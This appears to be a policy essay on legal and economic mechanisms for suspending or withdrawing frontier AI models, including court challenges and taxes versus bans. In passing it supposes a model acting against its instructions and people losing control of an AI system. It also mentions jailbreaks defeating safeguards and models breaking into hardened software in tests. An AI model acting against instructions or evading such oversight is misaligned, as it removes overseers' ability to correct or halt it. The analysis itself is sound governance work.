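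When an ability is dangerous in general but valuable to a fairly small group, the best choice is to limit access to vetted users, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for their strongest hacking tools. Vetting tends to favor large institutions over the small security teams that Z.ai wants to help. It also requires users to give up some privacy. Chamberlain Hrdlicka cites privacy as the reason Anthropic had no record of its users' nationality in June.

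A full shutdown is necessary when the model itself is acting against instructions, or when officials can't tell which users or functions are dangerous. In the second case, they could shut the model down for a few days, then switch to a milder measure once testers understood the problem.

### Whether the ability is already available elsewhere

Maldonado proposes that the government restrict an American closed model only after someone shows that open-weight or foreign systems don't already have the same ability. If those systems have it, the restriction doesn't improve security and pushes users toward models that American officials can't patch, monitor or switch off.

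One weakness is that if three American companies offered equally dangerous hosted models, each could defend its own by citing the other two, and officials could never act against just one. Maldonado's wording partly avoids this by counting only open-weight and foreign systems. Most of the models Anthropic cited in June were American and hosted, so they wouldn't count, though the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 would. In the three-company example, officials could restrict all three models at the same time.

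Companies could still point to foreign and open-weight models, so the least careful developer in the world would set the standard for everyone else. Once that developer published a dangerous model, no American company would have to withdraw an equally dangerous one. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's from 2021, would avoid this, but it could require a shutdown that no longer made anyone safer.

It is also hard to decide when two models have the same ability. In UK AISI and CAISI's tests, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. In a separate test, Kimi K3 gained full control of a target in none of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20. A developer could say that the ability to attack a company network was already available, and officials could reply that they were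 concerned about a model that did it reliably. Convenience matters too, because far more people can open a chatbot than can run a model with 320 billion parameters.

Proving that no other model has an ability would also take time. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, a single model, about three weeks after its release. If officials had to compare the hosted model with every plausible rival before acting, it might stay online throughout the most dangerous period.

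Availability elsewhere would therefore work better as a defense the developer can raise than as something officials must rule out before acting. Officials could issue a short-term order first, and the developer could then ask CAISI to run the same tasks on the models it named. If a published open-weight model succeeded about as often and at a similar cost, officials would have to lift the order or replace it with a milder one. If the open-weight model succeeded only one time in ten, officials could keep the order and repeat the comparison when a stronger open-weight model came out.

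## Whether shut-down orders would survive in court

A developer could ask a judge to cancel a shut-down order. No US court is known to have ruled on an order to shut down a model because of a capability test. Predictions therefore rest on cases about other products, legal scholarship, and two 2026 rulings in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

The table gives the probable result of four challenges, assuming that officials acted on a sound test showing a serious danger.

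| Challenge | Blocked release | Emergency suspension | Permanent withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Order survives if its standards are clear and court review is quick | Order probably survives for a few weeks | Order more likely to survive for hacking than for dangerous explanations |
| Compensation | None owed | None owed | Probably none, unless the government keeps the model for itself |
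| Fair hearing | Depends on whether the law entitles safe models to approval | Hearing can come afterwards, if it comes soon | Hearing must come first |
| Agency power | Needs a new law | Export law is a doubtful basis, but hard to challenge | Needs a new law |

### Which parts of a model are speech

A developer challenging a shut-down order under the First Amendment would first have to show that the order restricts somebody's speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would treat the parts of an AI system differently. Training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other. A model's parameters probably aren't, because they are machine instructions that no person reads. The model has no speech rights of its own, but its answers are probably protected as the speech of the person using it.

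The distinction between algorithms and parameters comes partly from *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. The courts sided with him because he was using readable code to explain his ideas. The decision isn't binding precedent, and it would do little to help a company publish trillions of numbers. Even if a court treated parameters as speech, the government could cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). There, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did.

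Scholars disagree more about a model's answers. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with speech rights is communicating when a model writes something. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, emphasizes listeners' rights. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though the foreign government that wrote it had no speech rights of its own. Mark and Scher reply that a falling tree doesn't speak just because somebody hears it, so speech requires someone who intends to communicate. A user who asks a model to draft a political leaflet clearly intends to communicate, but one who tells it to break into a hospital's computers doesn't.

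Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The 2026 rulings on Anthropic concern the company's own public statements, not what Claude writes.

### Whether a ban is a prior restraint

If a model's answers are speech, the developer's best argument is that blocking the model is a prior restraint, a government ban on expression before it takes place. US courts rarely allow prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government would have had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a district judge did stop a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped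 the case after a newspaper published similar material.

Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this standard if the government tries to keep AI research secret. They think limits on releasing models are closer to a licensing system, which courts allow if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, a court can review the decision, and the government has to justify a refusal.

The June order against the Claude models would probably not have met these conditions, because the Commerce Department gave neither reasons nor a standard for lifting the ban. The FRONTIER Act would do better, though a developer might have to wait up to 45 days for a court to examine anything except its constitutional claims. Anthropic's draft bill would do best, because officials would have to persuade a judge.

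The government would also have to justify the order, and the standard depends on whether the order targets particular content. An order that does must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while any other order needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. A developer would argue that a virology test is about content, because testers judge the model by what it writes. Mark and Scher accept that a court might agree. They think the government could still win by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the two groups in the case were about to attack the United States.

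*Holder* is a limited precedent because the ban covered help for named groups, whereas withdrawing a model would also restrict harmless speech, such as a student's use of it to write about Roman history. A court would therefore be more likely to uphold an order to block answers about making viruses than an order to withdraw the whole model, unless testers had shown that every filter failed. Mark and Scher also warn that some judges may find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

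The government has a better precedent when the concern is hacking. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would shut TikTok down in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but used the easier standard because Congress was worried about the collection of users' data, regardless of what users said. Officials could similarly argue that they were stopping attacks on computers. The developer would answer, correctly, that Congress itself had chosen to act against TikTok and that the law concerned control by a foreign adversary, but neither difference makes breaking into a computer a form of speech.

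### Whether the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A developer that had spent $1 billion training a model could argue that a permanent ban takes everything it paid for.

The government's closest precedent is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). During the Second World War, the government ordered many gold mines to close, partly so that the miners would move to mines producing metals needed for the war. The Supreme Court held that the owners were owed no compensation because the government had not taken over the mines or used them. The Court has been more generous to landowners who lose all the value of their land, but it said in 1992 that people who own goods for sale should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless.

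A model's owner would probably lose for the same reasons. It would still have the parameters, and could sell a weaker version or re-release the model with better safeguards. Courts also consider what an investor could reasonably expect, and a developer whose own safety policy promises to halt dangerous models can hardly claim that a halt was unexpected. A temporary suspension is even less likely to require compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

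The developer would have a much stronger claim if officials demanded the parameters and then used the model themselves or gave it to a competitor. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. A claim against an order to delete the parameters would be stronger than one against a shutdown but weaker than one against such a seizure. States have destroyed diseased trees to protect nearby orchards without paying for the trees' value, but an official who ordered deletion when sealed storage would have been just as safe would risk a lawsuit.

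### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The government must also give people a fair procedure before it deprives them of property or certain other interests. Courts have long made exceptions for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors seize and destroy food they considered rotten without hearing from the owner first. The owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food had been sound. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately halt mining that posed an imminent danger. The law set specific standards for these orders and required the government to answer a mine operator's request for temporary relief within five days.

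*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) offers a closer comparison to a capability test. New York officials suspended a trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after his racehorse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court ruled that officials could act on the test result before Barchi had a chance to dispute it. But the suspension was unconstitutional because state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, and Barchi might have served the whole 15 days before getting one. The FRONTIER Act would give the secretary 30 days to decide after a developer requested a hearing. A developer could reasonably object that this is too slow for an order that lasts 45 days.

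Anthropic's case against the Pentagon depended partly on whether there was a real emergency. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk without first telling it why. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Lin accepted that the government can sometimes act without warning, for example to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it, but she found no such urgency here.

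She also explained that a hearing would have let Anthropic correct a mistake within a day. The Pentagon's whole written case was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic can't reach the models once the military has deployed them. A developer facing a shut-down order could similarly use a hearing to point out that testers had used the wrong version of a model or that the test's answers had leaked.

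To defend an emergency suspension against Lin's reasoning, the government would argue that a working jailbreak on a public model is urgent, unlike a contract dispute. That argument would probably win for the first few days. But the June order lasted 18 days, and officials would have found it harder to explain why Anthropic still had no written reasons by the end. Urgency doesn't justify permanently withdrawing a model without a hearing, because officials can hold one while a suspension is in force.

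Whether a developer can demand a hearing over a blocked release depends on how legislators write the law. Mark and Scher advise legislators to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If officials must approve every model that isn't dangerous, a developer can claim a right to approval and demand a hearing when they refuse. If officials have full discretion, the developer has a weaker claim. But that much discretion would violate the free-speech rule requiring clear standards, so legislators can't safely use it to avoid hearings.

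Classified evidence makes a hearing harder but doesn't excuse the government from holding one. Lin relied partly on an August 2026 appeals court decision about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. Unless the government can show a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company respond, at least in writing. Judges can then read the classified evidence in private. This process would help a developer less if the test questions were classified, because it couldn't repeat the government's test without knowing them.

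### What Congress has authorized

An agency can shut down a model only if a law gives it that power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that the government needs a new law to license model releases. CAISI, which tests models mostly by agreement, could not ban a model on its own authority because of a bad test result.

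The Commerce Department would reply that the Export Control Reform Act, which it used in June, explicitly allows it to require licences. But according to Just Security, the power to send private letters covers activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. If a court asked whether Congress meant that power to cover a hospital's use of a chatbot, it would probably say no.

A developer would have difficulty getting a court to consider whether an export order was justified. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets judges cancel federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or contrary to law, but the export-control act exempts most decisions made under it from that review. A developer can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that officials went so far beyond the statute that no reading of it could justify their actions. In 2025 the Supreme Court called the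 second kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Anthropic won nearly all its claims before Judge Lin but lost its claim that President Trump had exceeded his authority. An export order might therefore stay in force even if most judges would consider it a mistake.

Under a law without that exemption, judges would decide for themselves what words such as "imminent" mean, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024. They would defer much more to the agency on scientific questions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". A court would be unlikely to overrule CAISI's judgment that six successful attacks out of ten showed a dangerous ability. But it could overturn an order if CAISI knew that the model had seen the test answers in training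 and didn't address the problem.

A vague trigger would give developers more grounds to challenge a shut-down order. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that legislators will struggle to define dangerous properties of models while experts still disagree about what they are and how to measure them. The paper proposes applying the rules to large developers instead of particular models. That would settle who has to submit to testing, but officials would still need a finding about a particular model before shutting it down. Some of those findings have become easier to make since 2025, now that testers have watched models break into well-defended software.

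Mark and Scher also worry that rulemaking could be too slow. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, and a test could stop being useful before they finish. Congress could exempt updates to the tests from that process.

### When an order punishes a critic

Officials cannot lawfully use even clear legal authority to punish a company for what it says. Anthropic made this argument in challenging its designations as a supply-chain risk, and two courts reached opposite conclusions within a month. The cases involved separate designations under different laws, but both arose from Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

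Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and thought that two of the government's actions did not fit a real fear of sabotage. A few days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to force the company to supply its models, which would have meant that they were essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating and wrote that "we are very close here".

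On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's explanation. Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government harmed it, and that the government did so because of the speech. It proved the first two but not the third. Anthropic had been calling for limits on AI for years, and during that time the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, so the majority concluded that it acted because of the refusal.

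The appeals court's timeline explains well why the Pentagon acted in February rather than earlier, but Lin's evidence is more persuasive on whether officials believed the danger they described. In a case about a shut-down order, a documented test result would help the government justify its timing and show that it believed the danger was real, especially if it had treated other developers with similar results the same way. In June, officials could have cited Amazon's warning from the day before. Anthropic could have replied that officials had left other models with the same vulnerabilities online.

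The appeals court also read the government's powers broadly. The supply-chain law covers anyone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system, and Anthropic argued that this meant hostile actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the company's motive didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant deliberate subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that ordinary contract terms could now count as a security risk. The law controls what the government buys, so it couldn't take a model away from the public. But the AI Kill Switch Act would send challenges to the same court, whose judges have now said they owe the Pentagon "more deference" on national security.

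The judges showed similar caution in April, when they refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. A developer that asked for a quick suspension of a shut-down order could expect the same response. It might have a better chance if it could show that the order would also harm hospitals and security teams.

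The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel decisions that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

### State orders and federal law

If California gained the power to shut down models, developers would probably argue that federal law overrides it. Congress can override state law explicitly, as the FRONTIER Act would for some state rules on AI. A court can also find that a state order conflicts with a federal decision, and two Supreme Court cases suggest when it would. In 2000 the Court blocked a lawsuit against a carmaker for not fitting airbags, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. In 2002 it allowed a lawsuit over a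 boat engine without a propeller guard, because the Coast Guard had merely decided not to require one.

California could therefore probably act against a model that CAISI had tested without objecting. Its case would be much weaker if Congress had let the Commerce Department decide which models stay online and the department had deliberately kept the model available for security teams to use.

Developers might also complain that California was regulating the whole country. The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in 2023, when it upheld the state's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the farms were outside California. Given that precedent, an order to stop offering a model to Californians would be fairly safe. A worldwide shut-down would be riskier, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

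### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

Some campaigners are not waiting for officials and have asked a court to stop AI companies from developing or deploying new models. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint cites past cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

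The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI. No company had filed a response by mid-November, and no court had ruled.

The plaintiffs may have standing to sue. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, but California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organization can qualify if it had to divert staff to deal with the practice. Winning the order they want will be much harder. A judge's order against future speech is a prior restraint, and this one would cover every new model, including harmless ones. California judges can also decline cases under this law that would require them to set complicated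 economic policy. A narrower request, such as an order to withdraw one model whose safeguards had failed a test, would have a better chance.

### European courts

In the European Union, the legal authority is clearer because the AI Act expressly lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. A provider could challenge the decision at the General Court within about two months, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The measure would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. EU judges rarely suspend a measure for financial loss alone, unless the company might not survive.

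The provider's best argument would usually be that the order is disproportionate. The Commission must show that withdrawing the model would reduce the danger and that no milder measure would reduce it as much. If a filter blocked nearly all the dangerous requests, the provider could argue that the Commission should have ordered the filter instead.

The Commission could reply that EU courts allow precaution when the science is uncertain. In 1998 the EU withdrew its approval of an antibiotic used to fatten farm animals, because it might make bacteria resistant to human medicines. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, argued that nobody had proved this. The General Court ruled against Pfizer in 2002, holding that authorities can act before they have proof, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A shut-down order would easily meet that standard if the model had broken into well-protected computers in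 a test, but it would be harder to defend if it relied on a forecast that the model's successor might do so.

Companies also have a right to be heard and to receive reasons. In the *Kadi* cases, the EU had frozen a man's money because he was suspected of supporting terrorism. The Court of Justice accepted that officials need not give warning before a freeze, but it held that they had to tell him their reasons afterwards and that judges could check the evidence, including secret material. The General Court was more lenient in 2022, when it upheld a ban on the Russian broadcaster RT that the EU had imposed without a hearing after the invasion of Ukraine. The court stressed that the situation was urgent and the ban was temporary.

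The court decided RT's case in less than five months because it used a fast procedure. Pfizer's case took more than three years, and any frontier model would be obsolete by then.

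## Whether economic models favour a tax or a withdrawal

Economists would describe a test-linked tax as control by price and a shut-down order as control by quantity, with the permitted quantity set at zero. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked when a government should prefer one to the other. His answer doesn't settle the question for AI, but several economists have since studied risky new technologies directly, and most of them favour some use of both.

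### Weitzman's rule

If officials knew exactly how much harm an activity did and what it would cost to reduce it, the choice between a price and a limit wouldn't matter, because for any limit, some price would produce the same result. Weitzman also rejected the common argument that prices require less information, because officials need to know the same things to set the right price as to set the right quantity.

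The choice between a tax and a limit matters when officials have to guess how a firm will respond. A tax sets what the firm pays for each unit but leaves officials unsure how many units it will produce, while a limit sets the number of units but leaves them unsure what it will cost the firm. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would attract whoever could fly most cheaply, but too few planes might turn up, and any extra ones would be useless. Ordering the flights would waste some money but get the right number.

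Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* restates the rule that a price works better than a limit when each extra unit of control has about the same benefit as the last but costs much more. They found that a price on greenhouse gases would have several times the expected net benefit of a limit.

Suppose each extra user of an AI model adds $20 of expected harm, however many users it already has. A tax of $20 per user is then right, because the developer will serve only users who are worth more than $20 to it, and officials don't need to know how many of those there are. Now suppose the harm is slight up to a million users and enormous beyond that, because defenders can't keep up. If officials set a tax that they expect to hold use at a million, but demand is stronger than they thought, 1.3 million people might sign up, whereas a limit would have kept use at a million.

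It isn't obvious which case a pandemic resembles. If every extra user has the same tiny chance of releasing a virus, expected harm rises roughly in proportion to the number of users, and Weitzman's rule favours a tax. The better arguments against a tax are that nobody knows the size of the harm, that developers and officials disagree about it, and that no company could pay for the damage.

The usual case for carbon taxes assumes that officials can put probabilities on the cost of cutting emissions. Hill (2024) found in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* that permits do better than taxes when officials are severely uncertain about how fast that cost rises. Hill's paper is about climate policy, but officials probably know even less about the cost of making AI models safe.

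Weitzman also mentions that a price is at a disadvantage when inspectors can't easily measure something on a continuous scale but can easily check whether it passes or fails. Capability tests fit this description well, because experts can agree much more easily that an AI model broke into a hardened browser than that its danger score should be 71 instead of 69.

### A developer more optimistic than the public

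*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies what happens when a developer is more optimistic than the public about the danger of its AI model and neither side ever persuades the other. In the first of two periods, the single developer can sell the AI model to everyone or run a limited trial. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the AI model is, though each extra user adds less to that chance. In the second period, everyone sees the result, and the developer either releases the AI model fully or withdraws it.

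Guerreiro and colleagues recall that people often thought it implausible that a company would restrict its own product to learn about its risks. They now cite Anthropic's April 2026 decision to give its Mythos model only to selected partners.

Leaving aside any harm that users do to themselves, society gains from a full release if

u ≥ (N + χ) × h

Here u is what each user gains, N is the number of households, and h is the harm each user is expected to do to each household. The term χ is 1 if the developer suffers the harm as a household does, and 0 if it doesn't.

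Suppose, with invented numbers, that each user gains 10 from an AI model and the developer can charge the full 10. Tests suggest that each user's use of the model does 3 of harm to each of nine households and to the developer, or 30 in total. Because this harm exceeds the gain of 10, the developer should withdraw the model. But the developer believes that it and each household would lose only 0.5 per user. Without regulation, it counts only its own loss, so it expects to earn 10 and lose 0.5 per user, and it releases the model.

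A government could tax realized damage, charging the developer for whatever harm the nine households suffer. This tax is the right size, but the developer doesn't believe it will have to pay most of it. It expects to pay 4.5 in tax and to suffer 0.5 in damage itself, a total of 5 per user. That is still less than 10, so it releases the model.

Officials could instead fix the tax in advance, using their own estimate of the harm. To make the developer's calculation match society's, the tax would have to be 29.5 per user. Of this, 27 covers the harm to the nine households, and 2.5 makes up for the developer's underestimate of the harm to itself. Officials can't work out the 2.5 without knowing what the developer privately believes. If they asked, the developer could claim to expect 3 of harm and cut its tax to 27.

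Officials don't need the exact figure, because any tax above 9.5 would make this developer withdraw. If the developer suffers none of the harm itself, the right tax is 27 whatever it believes. Guerreiro and colleagues assumed in their 2025 version that the developer always suffers some of the harm, while their 2026 version allows for both cases. The developer's private beliefs cause more serious problems at the trial stage.

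### The best tax after a trial and before one

Once the trial results are known, the best constant per-user tax is either zero or the whole price. If the trial shows harm of 0.8 to each of the ten users, the total harm is 8, which is less than the gain of 10, so officials should charge nothing and every developer will release. If it shows harm of 3 to each user, the total is 30, and officials should take the whole 10 so that even the most optimistic developer gains nothing from selling. No rate in between does better, because the only decision left is whether to release. Such a tax amounts to approval or a ban, and a court might well treat the higher rate as a penalty.

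Before the results are in, officials want a trial large enough to teach them something but small enough to limit the harm. A single tax rate can't get developers with different beliefs to all choose the right size. Suppose officials think the harm to each household is equally likely to be 6 or 0, an average of 3, and that quadrupling the size of a trial doubles the chance of finding out which. One developer agrees with them, while another is certain there is no harm.

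| Rule for the trial | Developer that agrees with officials | Developer certain there is no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 27 per user | The right size | About 5.5 times too large |
| Tax of 50 per user | About a fifth of the right size | The right size |
| Legal limit on users | The right size | The right size |

The confident developer will pay more to run a trial because it is sure that a profitable release will follow. The limit on users works for both developers because, without a tax, each wants more users than is best for society and so expands to the limit. Officials don't have to find out what either developer believes, which is the main reason Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a required trial followed by approval or withdrawal.

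They add that a tax could copy their rule if its rate varied. It would charge nothing for a trial of exactly the right size and take everything the developer hoped to earn from a trial of any other size. Their result therefore counts against a constant charge per user, not against every tax. In a 1978 article, Weitzman similarly treated prices and quantities as two cases of a single payment schedule. A price pays the firm the same amount for every unit, while a quantity target works like a penalty that grows as the firm moves away from the target.

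### If the assumptions are wrong

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs. But the developer might be right, and withdrawing a useful product would then be a mistake. The table shows what society gains or loses per user in the example.

| Policy | If the harm is 3 each | If the harm is 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Officials order a withdrawal | 0 | 0, missing a gain of 5 |
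| Officials fix a tax of 27 in advance | 0, because the developer withdraws | 0, missing a gain of 5 |
| Officials tax realized damage | Loss of 20, because the developer releases | Gain of 5 |

If only these two estimates are possible, withdrawal is better on average when officials have more than a one-in-five chance of being right. If the possible loss were smaller, they would need to be right more often. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on realized damage work well when developers know much more than officials, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce payment. They think the American reliance on lawsuits after harm occurs fits those conditions, while the European Union's testing and bans make more sense when the two sides disagree widely.

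They also assume that the developer can undo a release. If it can't, the results of a trial can't change any later decision, so there is no reason to require one. Officials should then allow the AI model if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. A tax of zero or the whole price would have the same effect, so regulation would no longer have an advantage over a tax. The developer of an open-weight model could keep some of the benefit of a trial by offering a hosted version first and publishing the parameters only if the results were good.

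The theory assumes that trial results are public and honest, but real developers can influence tests. In the example, release is worthwhile only if the harm to each household is 1 or less. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the developer of an AI model that tests at 1.1 can raise its revenue from zero to 10 per user by getting the result down to 1. Under a tax of nine times the measured harm, the same change would save it only 0.9 per user. An all-or-nothing rule, whether a ban or a tax, is therefore riskier than the theory implies when officials can't trust the tests.

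*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that learns about the danger in private. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. The paper finds that the rule that does best in the worst case combines a fixed fee for taking part with a hard limit on how far development can go.

Below the limit, extra development carries no extra tax, so the tax doesn't affect whether a developer that gets bad news continues or stops. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each month without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, so it keeps going when a regulator with the same information would have stopped. In this situation, the worst-case losses under a tax that rises steadily with development have no upper bound. Koh and Sanguanmoo would let regulators move the limit,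 but only in response to the regulators' own evidence about safety. The case for a limit depends less on the assumption that results are public than the case for a tax does.

Several conclusions become less certain when there is more than one developer. If officials withdraw one AI model, its users might move to an equally dangerous rival, so the withdrawal would prevent little of the harm. Each company might also wait for the others to run the costly trials. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Callander and Li, who found that competition makes it harder for regulators to get reliable information from better-informed firms, so regulators approve fewer useful products.

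Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the developer collects everything its product is worth to users. Suppose instead that each user gains 10 but pays only 4, and that each user's use does 6 of harm to other people. Society gains 4 per user, but a tax equal to the harm would exceed what the developer collects and make it withdraw the product. Approval does better in this case, because the developer can keep the 4 that each user pays. The assumption matters most for open-weight models, which many people use for free.

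The policy conclusion has also changed between versions. In the abstract of a 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough. When tests were cheap, combining testing with liability for harm came close to the best outcome, even if developers had limited money to pay damages. All the versions support testing, but they differ on what should follow it, depending on how the economists describe the problem.

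### Waiting for evidence or releasing to get it

Governments could also slow the spread of a dangerous technology instead of choosing between full release and withdrawal. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the industries using it could not then switch back. A disaster becomes less likely with each year that passes without one. In their model, the best policy is therefore to let industries adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do least damage.

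A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly, because its possible damage grows along with its abilities and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In an illustrative calculation, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average of 20 years before the disaster appears, and damage of one to five times an industry's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60. The inputs are rough guesses (the 20% is double experts' median estimate of existential risk), so the direction of the result is more useful than the exact adoption times.

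Firms would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each industry could correct this:

tax = m × λ × η × (D − F) × Q / (r − g)

In this formula, m is the chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back. D is the yearly damage to society and F is the part of it that firms bear, both as multiples of Q, the industry's output with the new technology. The interest rate is r, and the technology improves at rate g.

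A small change in the forecast of how fast the technology improves can turn the tax into an effective ban. In an industry where the damage would be four times output and firms would bear half of it, the tax starts at about 71% of output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and at 500% if it improves by 3.8%. Both results use the other figures from the illustration (a 50% chance of being unable to switch back and an interest rate of 4%).

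A single tax rate for every industry is easier to run but can't change the order in which industries adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The platforms would be among the first to adopt it however high the tax. A temporary ban on the most dangerous uses can change the order, and they find that combining a uniform tax with such a ban works better than either alone. For AI, that might mean taxing frontier models in general and blocking their most dangerous functions until the evidence improves.

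Their argument for delay depends on officials learning about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks what happens if officials can learn only from real use. Suppose an AI model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Officials think there is a 40% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does 30 of damage in each period. A full release in the first period would show whether the model is harmful.

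In the first period, release loses 2 on average (10 minus 40% of 30). But there is a 60% chance that the AI model proves harmless and brings another 10 in the second period, which is worth 6 on average. If officials can withdraw a harmful model, release gains 4 overall. If they can't, the continuing damage adds an average loss of 8, and release loses 4 overall, so they should keep the model off the market.

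This theory sometimes favours irreversible release. If the chance of harm in the example were 35%, the best choice would be to release the AI model to a little under half of its potential users and expand only if nothing went wrong. But a partial release is a poor way to test for biological weapons risk, because the first sign of harm might be a pandemic.

Real AI models fit both theories in part. OpenAI didn't have to release GPT-6 Astra to learn that it could break into a hardened browser. But testers spent thousands of hours testing Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still reported a gap in them two days after its release. Gans expects laboratory tests to work worst when the harm depends on how people respond to a product. Tests of a dangerous ability are therefore a better reason for delay than worries about how millions of people will use an AI model, as long as the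 developer can still withdraw the model.

### Disasters larger than the company

A tax on realized damage has the same weakness as a lawsuit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the developer of the earlier AI model, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, could pay at most $10 billion. Its expected tax would be only $1 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. The $4 million filter that halves the risk was worth buying under a tax on expected harm, but it would now save the developer only $500,000, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

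Guerreiro and colleagues study a similar problem by capping each period's tax at the developer's revenue. In the invented example with nine households, a developer that turned out to be wrong would owe 27 per user after collecting 10. A tax on realized damage fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose both sides think there is a 1-in-10 chance that each user does 180 of harm to other people, and no harm otherwise. The expected harm is 18, which exceeds the gain of 10. But the developer can lose at most the 10 it collected, and only in the bad case, so it expects to keep 9 and releases the model.

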